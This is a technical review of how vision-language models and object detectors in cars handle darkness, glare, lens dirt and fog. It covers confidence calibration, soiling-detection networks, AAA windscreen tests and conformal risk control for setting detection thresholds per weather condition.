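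The accuracy of 0.22 is in doubt, though. A day later, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) reported 0.60 for the same model on the same kind of images with the same dimming. The second paper counts a bare label such as "Beignets" as a valid answer, which may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it, because 99% of the model's replies across all conditions included a readable confidence and so were more than a bare label. If 0.60 is right, the model would be less overconfident in severe darkness than the first study suggests, but temperature scaling would still widen the gap, from about 0.27 to 0.38.

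Neither form of dimming closely reproduces backlight. Multiplying the whole image by 0.15 darkens the sky too, so software could partly undo it by brightening everything. In a backlit scene, the sky is already white and only part of the frame needs brightening. The glare condition only overexposes the image, without adding a veil or a bright light source.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks internal confidence in more models. Its test set, Bench-C, has 849 multiple-choice questions, each with 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. Across 13 VLMs, corruption turned 23% of the originally right answers into wrong ones. When a model goes from a right answer with confidence p on the clean image to a wrong one with confidence p′, the distance between confidence and correctness grows from 1 − p to p′. The average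 increase was 0.679. Since p can't exceed 1, average confidence in the wrong answers must have been at least 0.679.

The 23% figure covers all the corruptions together, from blur to brightness changes, so the figure for darkness alone may be different. It is also higher than it would be for ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers tend to change under corruption.

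### Whether larger models do better

*Bigger or Cheaper?* compared three versions of Qwen2-VL that fit into the same 16 GB of memory. One had 2 billion parameters at full 16-bit precision. The other two, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, were quantized, meaning their parameters were rounded to 4 bits to save space.

| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.935 |
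| AUROC, internal confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy in severe low light | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Quantization hardly affected the small model's accuracy but made its internal confidence much less useful. A carmaker that compresses a model to fit its hardware and checks only accuracy would miss this. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that quantization can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. On 100 blurred images, its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost no accuracy at 16 bits but lost 3 points at 4 bits.

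The larger model had much better internal confidence, but its stated confidence was still close to guessing in low light, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.56. In the fog experiment, by contrast, the larger Qwen model lowered its stated confidence while its internal confidence stayed high. Larger models therefore don't reliably do better on either kind of confidence.

Ferdous then set a threshold on internal confidence so that each quantized model answered for 90% of the clean images, and kept that threshold for the damaged images. In severe glare, the small model answered 65% of the questions and got 18% of those wrong. The large model answered 44%, all correctly. In severe darkness, the large model answered 39%, again all correctly.

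All 39 answers that passed the threshold were correct, which is the best result for a fixed threshold in any of these experiments, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. The threshold also withheld at least 41 correct answers, since the large model would have been right on 80 of the 100 dark images.

Published tests of commercial models rarely include glare. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested the stated confidence of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with blur, compression or random noise. Noise is relevant to backlight because brightening an underexposed image amplifies its noise. On the easier questions, every model's mean confidence was above its accuracy at every severity. In one example, GPT-4 Vision was 95% confident that a sheep had a tag on its ear, and after mild noise was added, it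 was 95% confident that there was nothing unusual.

The models sometimes refused to answer when the image was badly damaged. Borszukovszki and colleagues left these refusals out of both accuracy and ECE, much as a detector's ECE leaves out missed cars. The omission matters less here, because the user can at least see from a refusal that something is wrong.

Newer models show similar overconfidence when their inputs are damaged in other ways. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which corrupts one or more of a model's input types, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5% while its confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) asked four models to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The share of wrong answers rated "high" rose from 17% to 32% when text, video and audio were all corrupted.

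*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of large 2026-era models on real driving images, and it covers whether they can tell what is visible. Its scenes were recorded in normal weather, fog, rain, sleet and snow, but not specifically in sun glare. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to judge whether an object was fully, partly or not at all observable. For the camera image, GPT-5 was right 48.8% of the time and Gemini 63.8%. Gemini's score may be inflated, because Yan and colleagues used the same model to refine the labels before people checked the questions.

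GPT-5 chose a cautious action in 92.2% of cases but identified the source of the risk in only 53.3%. For Gemini, the figures were 99.8% and 68.3%. A cautious car may slow down in time for a pedestrian hidden by the sun, but it can't steer around a pedestrian it hasn't located.

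## Dirt on the lens and the networks that detect it

Mud on the lens stays in the picture until something removes it, unlike glare, which ends when the car turns away from the sun. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways soiling differs from bad weather: it can be removed by a cleaning system, its pattern changes little from frame to frame, and it can block the camera completely if it is opaque mud.

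Dirt is most likely to affect the fisheye cameras around the car, which cover the area within about 10 m for parking and slow driving. Their lenses are exposed to the road (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019, *WoodScape*), whereas the front camera sits behind the windscreen.

### How dirt changes the image

Dirt is too close to the lens to be in focus. Light from one distant point arrives as a bundle about as wide as the lens opening, and a speck on the glass may block only part of it. If the speck blocks a share m of the bundle, the pixel's value is roughly

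I′ = (1 − m)I + mB

where I is the value with a clean lens and B is the brightness of the dirt. A speck 1 mm across blocks at most a ninth of a bundle 3 mm wide, so most of the contrast survives. If the bundle is only 0.5 mm wide, the same speck can block all of it and leave a blurred blot. Fisheye lenses usually have narrow bundles because their focal lengths are short.

The fog equation has the same form, with the transmission t in place of 1 − m. But m depends on position in the image, not on distance, so a patch of mud hides an object 5 metres away as much as one 100 metres away.

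A patch of dirt on the lens stays in one place in the image, so most objects soon move out from behind it. The exception is an object on a collision course. If the car and a cyclist are going to collide and both move in straight lines at constant speed, the cyclist stays in the same direction as seen from the car, so the patch can hide the cyclist until the cyclist looks larger than the patch.

Mud and dust are usually opaque, while water and ice are usually transparent. In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) define the two types by what a person can see. Nobody can tell what is behind the dirt in an opaque region, while in a transparent region the scene is blurred or deformed but its colours are still recognisable. Water can therefore be opaque too, and they found that it often was.

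### A hidden car gets no box

Where opaque mud covers the lens, the image shows a smooth patch with no trace of a car behind it, so a detector will usually output no box there, as in dense fog. Boxes elsewhere in the image can still have confidence scores of 0.9.

For the covered area, the car needs the probability that an object is present although the detector found none. Suppose that a region contains a pedestrian one time in ten, and that through a clean lens the detector misses 20% of pedestrians and never reports one that isn't there. When it reports nothing, the probability of a pedestrian is

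(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

If mud covers the region, the detector misses every pedestrian, and the probability is 10%. The risk is more than four times as high, but no confidence score has changed.

In experiments, detectors missed many objects when the lens was dirty or wet. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, filmed a pedestrian with a car-mounted camera for 100 seconds in each condition. The small detector YOLOv4-tiny found the pedestrian in every frame in dry weather but in only 8.3% of frames in rain. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), spray completely blocked the camera's view when the cleaning system was off, and the detector didn't recognise the vehicle ahead. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) laid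 pictures of dirt, rain, ice and condensation over road images. Ice and condensation severely affected every detector, though the paper notes that the results depend on which overlay picture is used.

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, simulated dirty lenses by blurring patches of the images from six cameras, using the outlines of real dirt from the WoodScape dataset. They then ran BEVFusion, a system that locates objects in three dimensions. With cameras alone, mean average precision fell from 35.6% to 20.9%, and the system missed or misplaced many objects, especially distant ones. With a clean lidar (a laser scanner) as well, it fell only from 68.5% to 65.7%. The blurred patches still contain some information, so opaque mud would probably do more harm.

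Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel. A standard segmentation network has to label even the pixels covered by mud, so it can mislabel them where a detector would report nothing. *Let's Get Dirty* measured this by painting artificial dirt onto clean images and comparing the predicted regions with the true ones. The scores are mean IoU in per cent, computed on pixels instead of boxes.

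| Dataset | Training images | Clean test images | Soiled test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoodScape | Clean | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| WoodScape | Soiled | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Cityscapes | Clean | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Cityscapes | Soiled | 35.5 | 38.0 |

Training on soiled images recovered much of the loss, partly because the network learned to fill in the covered area from its surroundings. This works for a road that continues on both sides of a patch of dirt, but not for a child completely hidden by the patch, because nothing in the surroundings shows that the child is there. The same software also generated the dirt in both the training and test images, so the gain may be smaller with real mud.

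Few studies measure calibration under lens dirt. The experiments above report detection rates, average precision or mean IoU. The calibration study by Mahin and colleagues leaves out dirt, and the lens-occlusion test by Mammen and colleagues covers only VLMs. New tools could make such a study easier. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds soiling patterns to a public driving dataset. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) offers software that has 41 kinds of camera fault at four severity levels and records the severity for every frame. An engineer could use these labels to plot a detector's confidence and miss rate against fault severity.

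### SoilingNet and WoodScape

Since a detector's scores don't reveal that part of the lens is covered, carmakers need a separate network to detect dirt. SoilingNet, from the car-parts supplier Valeo, was an early one. Valeo's staff put dirt on the lenses, drove around and repeated this with new patterns. They took every tenth frame from short videos, which gave 76,448 images from the four cameras around the car. Annotators drew polygons around the dirt and marked each polygon as opaque or transparent. About 48% of the training images were clean. WoodScape made 5,000 of the soiling images public, along with a small baseline network that scored 84.5% at classifying whole images.

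SoilingNet divides a 1280 × 800 pixel image into tiles of 64 × 64 pixels and predicts the type of soiling in each. To save computing power, it shares its first layers with the car's object detector and adds only a few of its own.

The network detected about 99% of the soiled tiles on every camera, but about four in ten of the tiles it flagged on the front camera were false alarms. Its precision was 59% on that camera and 71% on the right-hand camera, the highest of all. Uřičář and colleagues report that the network often misclassified motion blur at high speed as transparent soiling. A version trained only on front and rear images did worse on the side cameras, which have a very different perspective.

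### From one label per tile to coverage

Early systems gave each tile its highest-scoring class and started the washer if most tiles were not clean. Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, criticise this rule with the example of a tile that scores 47% for clean, 5% for transparent, 13% for semi-transparent and 35% for opaque. The system treats this tile as clean because clean has the highest score.

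Their network instead predicts coverage, the share of the tile's area that belongs to each of the four classes. The four shares add up to 1, as softmax probabilities do. But a softmax probability of 0.47 for "clean" would indicate low confidence in the tile's label, while a coverage of 0.47 means that dirt affects 53% of the tile, which the network may predict with high confidence.

Das and colleagues used 105,987 images and divided each into a grid of 4 × 4 tiles. For N tiles with true coverage tᵢⱼ and predicted coverage pᵢⱼ of class j in tile i, the error is

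RMSE = √[(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (tᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)²]

The error for each class was between 0.095 and 0.107, or about 10% of a tile's area. That is accurate enough to decide when to wash the lens, but much too coarse to tell whether dirt hides a person. In an image of 1280 × 800 pixels, each of the 16 tiles has 64,000 pixels. If a fisheye lens spreads 190° evenly over the width, a pedestrian 10 m away covers about 19 × 65 pixels, or 2% of a tile.

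Das and colleagues also tested the network on classifying each tile by its main class. Each row below shows how the network labelled the tiles of one true class.

| True class | Labelled clean | Labelled transparent | Labelled semi-transparent | Labelled opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Transparent | 1% | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Semi-transparent | 1% | 12% | 70% | 17% |
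| Opaque | 1% | 2% | 9% | 89% |

The network mostly confused neighbouring types of dirt, which human annotators struggle to tell apart too. It also often labelled clouds and areas overexposed by the sun as opaque soiling.

With all three types of dirt counted as one class, the network found 99.2% of the soiled tiles, and 84.7% of the tiles it flagged were soiled. But a third of the test tiles were soiled, far more than on a typical drive. If only 1% were soiled and the error rates stayed the same, about nine in ten flagged tiles would be false alarms. Waiting for a flag to persist over several frames would remove some of them, because a cloud mistaken for dirt usually moves through the image as the car turns, while mud stays in place.

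### What has replaced the tile networks

By 2025, researchers were using segmentation networks to label the dirt pixel by pixel. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) compared nine of them on WoodScape's public images. The best, FPNet, labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly. This figure isn't directly comparable with TiledSoilingNet's 87.4%, which is the share of tiles labelled correctly on different data. Beránek and colleagues also treat the older network's tiles as 4 × 4 pixels, whereas Das and colleagues describe a grid of 4 × 4 tiles per image.

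Beránek and colleagues' check of the WoodScape dataset matters more than the ranking. The images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the original split puts frames from the same run into both the training and test sets. A network can therefore score well by recognising a patch of mud it has already seen. Their new split keeps all frames from a run in the same set.

They also found 685 images with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous ones and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones. If these groups don't overlap, they make up about half of the 5,000 images. Removing the wrong and ambiguous labels from the training set hardly changed accuracy but shortened training. The test set kept its original labels, so part of the remaining 6% error may come from faulty labels.

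More precise outlines don't show how much the dirt impairs the image. *A Static-to-Temporal Framework for Interpretable Camera Lens Soiling Severity Estimation* (2026) criticizes SoilingNet and its successors for mainly describing the extent of the dirt. A thin film of dust and a layer of mud can cover the same area, but only the mud hides a pedestrian completely. The framework therefore estimates severity and tracks it over time.

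### Washing the lens, switching functions off and lowering confidence

The most direct use of a soiling detector is to start a lens washer. Valeo's system sprays warm water, which also melts ice, and some systems then blow the remaining water away. False alarms waste water, so the tank needs refilling more often.

Cleaning may also be incomplete. Sabry and colleagues blew a jet of air across the lens during rain, using parts that cost less than 100 euros. The detector then found the pedestrian in 41.6% of frames, up from 8.3%, but still missed the pedestrian in more than half. A car should therefore check the image again after cleaning before it relies on the camera.

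If cleaning fails, the car can switch off only the functions that need the covered area, so that it doesn't needlessly disable the others. The right response also depends on the function. In one example from *Let's Get Dirty*, a network still detected a bus behind a large water drop but segmented the road in the same area much less accurately.

The remaining option is to keep the functions running and lower their confidence. Uřičář and colleagues suggest using the severity of the soiling for this, but simply scaling down detection scores can make the system less cautious. Suppose a detector gives a partly covered car a score of 0.6, and the system multiplies it by 0.7 because dirt covers 30% of the area. The new score is 0.42, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system discards the car. It would be safer to keep the original score, pass the coverage on separately and mark the covered area as unobserved.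 The planning software could then slow the vehicle in case something is there.

The output for clean areas of the image may need some caution too. Most of these detectors use convolutional networks, which combine information from a wide area of the image, so dirt in one place can affect the output in another. Uřičář and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had studied how such networks behave when part of the lens is dirty.

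### ClearSightNet and the limits of a single percentage

NVIDIA's ClearSightNet, which Bajpayee describes in *DRIVE Labs*, produces two masks for the camera image. One marks blocked regions, where mud, snow or saturation by the sun generally makes perception impossible. The other marks regions where water drops, fog or milder glare reduce visibility, so the car should have less confidence in what it perceives there.

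Labeling an area overexposed by the sun as opaque is an error for TiledSoilingNet, but the equivalent label is correct for ClearSightNet because the camera can't see anything there, whether the cause is dirt or sunlight. ClearSightNet's categories are more useful for deciding how far to trust the image, but deciding whether to wash the lens also requires knowing the cause, since water helps with mud but not with sunlight. ClearSightNet takes about 1 millisecond per frame on NVIDIA's Xavier car computer. Bajpayee gives no accuracy figures.

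ClearSightNet also outputs the percentage of the image affected, but such a figure doesn't show where the dirt is. If a front camera image is divided into 20 tiles, four rows of five, and dirt completely covers six of them, the figure is 30% whichever six are covered.

| Row of tiles | What the row shows | Covered tiles, dirt at the top | Covered tiles, dirt in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sky | 5 | 0 |
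| 2 | Sky and rooftops | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Lane ahead, with traffic | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | Road close to the car | 0 | 3 |
| Whole image | | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The car can still follow its lane and see the traffic in it when the dirt is at the top of the image, but it can't see its own lane at all when the dirt is in the middle. A limit of 25% would stop the car from using either image, and a limit of 40% would allow both. The older rule of washing the lens only when most tiles are dirty would leave the dirt in place in both cases.

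One solution is to give each tile a weight wᵢ for a particular function, with weights that add up to 1, and to calculate Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is the share of tile i that dirt covers. For lane keeping, the six tiles that show the lane might get a weight of 0.12 each and the other 14 a weight of 0.02 each. The sum is then 12% with dirt at the top and 72% with dirt in the middle. Reading traffic lights would need different weights, because the lights often appear high in the image.

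*Evaluation of Camera Recognition Performance under Blockage Using Virtual Test Drive Toolchain* suggests cleaning the lens when the concentration of the blockage exceeds 10%, because the camera in its simulations recognised most objects at or below that level. But a small patch over the lane ahead could matter well below that level. Yellow and grey dirt also impaired recognition more than black dirt did.

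### Dirty windscreens on a test track

The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested complete cars for its report *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). To make the dirt pattern repeatable, its researchers dipped a 15 cm square stamp in a mixture of dirt and insect particles and pressed its random spots onto the windscreen in front of the camera.

Four cars (a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan) each drove in a marked lane at 72 km/h with lane keeping on, four times with clean glass and four times with dirty glass. AAA concluded that the dirt had little effect. The Buick and the Toyota each left the lane in one of their four runs with dirty glass, but the Toyota also left it in one run with clean glass.

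AAA tested automatic braking on all the cars except the Volkswagen. Each car approached a stationary dummy car four times for each combination of speed and windscreen condition.

| Speed | Collisions, clean windscreen | Collisions, dirty windscreen |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 56 km/h | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Both collisions were light impacts by the Buick. AAA says 56 km/h is close to the highest speed at which such systems can avoid a collision, so the difference is probably due to chance rather than a benefit of dirt. Simulated rain had a larger effect. The cars crossed a lane marking in 69% of the rainy runs and hit the dummy in 17% of runs at 40 km/h and 33% at 56 km/h.

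Even with no collisions in 24 dirty runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 12%. Braking systems can also use radar, which dirt on the windscreen doesn't affect, so the braking results may show little about the camera. The spots were also moderate. AAA points out that it didn't test denser patterns, and cars in ordinary use can get much dirtier.

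## A confidence threshold set separately for each weather condition

A lower threshold can recover some of the objects that a detector misses in fog or darkness, but it also produces more false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) use a statistical method called conformal risk control to decide how far to lower the threshold in each condition. They do not change the detector, which is YOLOv8x, a large version of YOLOv8 trained on COCO.

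### How conformal risk control chooses a threshold

The method needs n labelled images from one condition, such as fog, that the detector did not train on. The engineer also sets a budget α, the largest average share of objects that the detector may miss. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Run the detector on every image and keep all its candidate boxes, even those with scores near zero.
2. For each possible threshold θ, find the miss fraction of every image, which is the share of its labelled objects without a matching box that scores at least θ. Call the mean over the n images R.
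3. Choose the highest θ for which nR/(n+1) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

The term 1/(n+1) allows for the next image on the road, by assuming that the detector will miss every object in it. With n = 100 and α = 0.2, R may be at most (0.2 × 101 − 1)/100 = 0.192. In an invented example, the calculation might look like this:

| Threshold θ | Mean miss fraction R | (100R + 1)/101 | Within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.340 | 0.347 | No |
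| 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.257 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.198 | 0.206 | No |
| 0.15 | 0.190 | 0.198 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.178 | Yes |

The engineer chooses a threshold of 0.15. At 0.20, the measured mean is just under the budget, but one more image with every object missed would push the mean over.

The proof in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) depends on the images being exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. If the 100 calibration images and the next image from the road are exchangeable, the road image is equally likely to be any of the 101, so its expected miss fraction is the mean over all 101. A threshold that keeps this mean within 20% therefore does the same for the expected miss fraction on the road. The engineer can't calculate that threshold, because the road image has no labels, but the worst-case allowance ensures that the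 chosen threshold is never higher than it.

This guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets and road images, but not necessarily for a particular image or an unlucky calibration set. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to medical images of gut polyps with a budget of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the miss rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The spread would be wider with 100 calibration images.

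The method also places two conditions on the detector. First, lowering the threshold must never increase the number of misses, which is true here because the software matches boxes to objects in order of score. Second, the most cautious setting must always meet the budget. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) restates this condition. Object detectors don't satisfy the second condition. Taylor and colleagues found that YOLOv8x misses 11% to 18% of objects even at a threshold of 0.001. If an image contains two cars and the detector never finds one of them, the miss fraction is at least 50% at every threshold.

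The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover this use. The guarantee should still nearly hold when the average at the lowest threshold is well below the budget, but 18% is close to 20%, and no threshold can meet a budget of 10%. A carmaker could satisfy the condition by adding a more cautious setting, such as treating the whole frame as unobserved and slowing down, which would count as missing nothing.

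### SeqCRC and what its threshold step counts

Taylor and colleagues started from SeqCRC, a method that Andéol, Mossina and colleagues designed for object detectors in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025). SeqCRC first sets the confidence threshold, then calculates a margin to add around each box and a set of possible classes for each object. The margin and the class set each have their own error budget.

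The later steps depend on which boxes the first step keeps, so SeqCRC calculates two thresholds. The deployed detector uses the lower one, which includes the allowance for the next image. SeqCRC uses the slightly higher one, which leaves out the allowance, only to calibrate the margins and class sets.

For the threshold step, Andéol and colleagues mainly use losses that count boxes without checking where they are. An image with three pedestrians has a loss of zero once the detector keeps three boxes, even if all three are around lamp posts. For the weather experiments, Taylor and colleagues instead required a box to overlap the object with an IoU of at least 0.5 and belong to the same group of classes (vehicle, two-wheeler or person).

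Taylor and colleagues tried to reproduce SeqCRC on COCO, and their results show why the stricter rule matters. The threshold step kept 11.5 boxes per image, close to the published 11.7, but the margins were far smaller than reported. In one configuration, the margins stretched the boxes by a factor of 1.24 instead of 4.54. Taylor and colleagues attribute the difference to the official code, which misplaces YOLO's boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. With batches of eight images, the detector's average precision fell from 45.1% to 10.7%. In a smaller test with such batches, the stretch factor rose to 4.70, but the number of boxes kept hardly changed. The threshold step still met its guarantee, although many boxes were nowhere near an object.

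### Results on DAWN and BDD100K

For the weather experiments, Taylor and colleagues set a budget of 20%. They repeatedly split the DAWN images for each kind of weather at random into a calibration half and a test half, keeping near-duplicates in the same half.

With a single threshold for all four kinds of weather, the model missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the miss budget there in 98% of 200 splits. If this threshold used up the budget over the whole dataset, the model must have missed only about 18% of objects in rain, snow and sandstorms, which offset the excess misses in fog. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

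These values closely match the formula's predictions. DAWN has between 187 (rain) and 256 (fog) usable images per weather condition, so half of a set gives roughly 94 to 128 calibration images, for which the formula allows a mean miss fraction of 19.1% to 19.4%. The agreement confirms that the method works when the calibration and test images are exchangeable, as random halves of the same collection are by design. Images from a new foggy morning on another road may not be exchangeable with the calibration images.

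On BDD100K, a confidence threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Setting separate thresholds for night images brought the share of missed objects back to 20% or less, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

All these figures are averages over images, so an image with one pedestrian counts as much as one with nine cars. If the detector finds all nine cars but misses the pedestrian, the average miss fraction is 50%, although it missed only one object in ten. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, prefer the average over images because a rate pooled over all objects can hide poor results on a few difficult images.

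### What 117 false alarms say about the guarantee

A guarantee on misses does not limit other errors, such as false alarms. A detector could satisfy it by covering the whole frame with boxes of every size. If a night image contains ten objects and the detector finds eight of them along with 117 false alarms, only 6% of its boxes are correct, and a car could not brake for every box.

Software that runs after the detector could discard boxes that appear in only one or two frames, but it might also discard a faint pedestrian. The guarantee covers only the detector's output before this filtering. To guarantee anything about the car's behaviour, the engineer would have to calibrate the detector and the filter together.

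The number of false alarms is still useful because it shows how well the scores separate real objects from background in each condition. On DAWN, the detector could reach the 20% budget with a few extra boxes. At night on BDD100K, many of the objects it needed to recover scored no higher than a large number of empty patches. Differences in cameras and labels between the datasets may explain part of the gap.

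Hulsman and colleagues found a similar range in lung scans. They required the detector to find an average of 90% of the nodules (small growths) in each scan. They used the same detector throughout but varied which nodules it had to find, according to how many radiologists had marked them.

| Nodules to find | Found at threshold 0.5 | False alarms per scan | Found with risk control | False alarms per scan |
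|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by at least three radiologists | 90.3% | 1.7 | 91.4% | 2.3 |
| Marked by at least one radiologist | 71.3% | 1.7 | 90.7% | 118.4 |

With a fixed threshold, the harder task led to more misses, while the number of false alarms stayed the same. Risk control kept misses within the target, but false alarms rose. The method determines which kind of error a difficult image causes, without making the image easier.

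Training a model with risk control in mind can reduce false alarms more than setting the threshold afterwards. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), it cut the false positive rate for detecting gut polyps by 23% to 42% by comparison. Even a 42% cut would leave 68 of the 117 false alarms in the worst night condition.

### Setting the price of a miss directly

Taylor and colleagues propose to make the price an input. Their setting λ is the number of false alarms that the user would accept to avoid one missed object. If a rule misses M objects and raises F false alarms, its total cost is

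C = λM + F

Suppose a box has a probability p of containing a real object. Keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping is cheaper, or at least no worse, when 1 − p ≤ λp, which gives the rule

keep the box if p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

| λ | Lowest probability kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

At λ = 9, the system keeps a box with a 15% chance of being a pedestrian, because the expected loss is 0.85 if it keeps the box and 1.35 if it drops it.

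Many engineers choose the threshold with the best F1 score. By the same calculation, that choice corresponds to λ ≈ 1.8 in this system, so they are in effect treating a missed object as less than twice as bad as a false alarm. F2, a version of the score that gives more weight to finding objects, corresponds to λ ≈ 6.2.

The rule works only if p is calibrated, and YOLOv8x's own score isn't reliable enough to use as p. Taylor and colleagues therefore trained gradient-boosted trees, a model made of many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. For every box, the trees receive 68 values from the detector, including the score, the size of the box, its overlap with stronger boxes and the probabilities of other classes. The training data came from 3.34 million boxes in 21,831 BDD100K images, and the trees need no weather label.

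### What has evidence behind it so far

On other BDD100K images, the expected calibration error (ECE) of these probabilities was only 0.11 percentage points. But the training set has about 153 candidate boxes per image and, as in the ACDC test, the low ECE could be due to a large number of boxes that are easy to reject. It is more useful to check what share of the boxes near the cut-off are real objects.

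That check failed in DAWN fog. Among boxes with an estimated probability of about 9.1%, the cut-off for λ = 10, 17% were real, so the system drops boxes that it should keep. A true probability of 17% at the cut-off corresponds to λ ≈ 5, so a user who is willing to accept ten false alarms per avoided miss gets a system that accepts only about five. One likely reason is that a faint box in BDD100K is usually a false alarm, whereas in fog it is more often a real car with little contrast. Taylor and colleagues plan to recalibrate the probabilities for each condition.

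They also report that separate thresholds for each kind of weather didn't reduce the total cost, which was 0.98 to 1.03 times the cost with one threshold. This result and the DAWN results can both hold, because meeting a miss budget and minimising cost are different goals. To meet a miss budget in fog, the engineer must lower the threshold until the detector finds enough objects, however many false alarms that causes. The threshold that minimises cost depends only on the boxes with scores near it. If a score of 0.1 means about the same chance of a real object in fog and in clear air, the lowest-cost threshold is also about the same, even though the detector misses more in fog.

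Taylor and colleagues have yet to carry out much of the evaluation. They plan to measure recall, precision and false alarms at five settings of λ and to compare the cost with that of simpler rules. They also plan to apply conformal risk control to λ itself. The system would calculate the smallest λ that meets the miss budget in the current condition and use it whenever the user's setting is lower. This would restore the guarantee on misses, but the car would again have to identify which condition it is in.

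### When the images on the road differ from the calibration set

Weather lasts for hours, so a car in fog records thousands of frames from one fog bank, on one road and through one camera, rather than a random sample of all foggy images. These frames may all be harder than the average calibration image.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a limit on how much the guarantee can weaken, using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The expected miss fraction is at most α plus the sum of the distances between each calibration image's distribution and the road image's. With α = 0.2, 100 calibration images and a distance of only 0.01 for each, the limit is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, which is uninformative because a miss fraction can't exceed 1.

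Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, derive a much tighter limit. If the images are independent, the same example gives about 0.22. Their method also lets the engineer give each calibration image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, according to how relevant it is to the current one. The condition for the threshold becomes

(Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ + 1) / (Σᵢ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ is the miss fraction of image i. Suppose that 30 of 100 foggy images have about the same visibility as the road ahead and get a weight of 1, while the other 70 get 0.1. The weights add up to 37, so the weighted mean may be at most (0.2 × 38 − 1)/37 = 0.178 instead of 0.192. The threshold suits the current fog better, but the calibration set has in effect shrunk from 100 images to 37.

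In a simulation with sudden changes in the data, weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a budget of 20%. For real fog, nobody knows the distances in the formula, so the engineer has to guess the weights. If the calibration images come from a different camera, the distance may be close to 1 for all of them, and no choice of weights would help.

### When the car doesn't know the weather

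A threshold for fog is useful only if the car recognises fog. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone, but their estimators did not isolate fog. *BDD100K* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, had already reported that a network labelling images by weather and type of scene was right only about 50% to 60% of the time. Fauzan and Surya's suggestion to estimate visibility before questioning a VLM has the same problem.

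The car may not need to know for certain which weather condition it is in. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier that gives a probability for each condition and use these probabilities to weight the calibration data. The same idea could be applied to a detector. Suppose that at some confidence threshold the detector misses 12% of objects in clear weather and 30% in fog, and that the limit is 20%. If the classifier gives fog a probability of 40% and clear weather 60%, the expected miss rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 12% = 19.2%, which is within the limit. At a fog probability of 60% it is 22.8%, so the car has to lower the threshold.

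The guarantee then depends on the classifier's calibration, which may fail in unfamiliar weather just as the detector's does. Wang and colleagues prove the guarantee for a perfect classifier and for some weaker kinds of calibration. It also holds only on average across frames that the classifier cannot tell apart. In the example where fog has a 40% probability, the detector still misses 30% of objects when fog is actually present.

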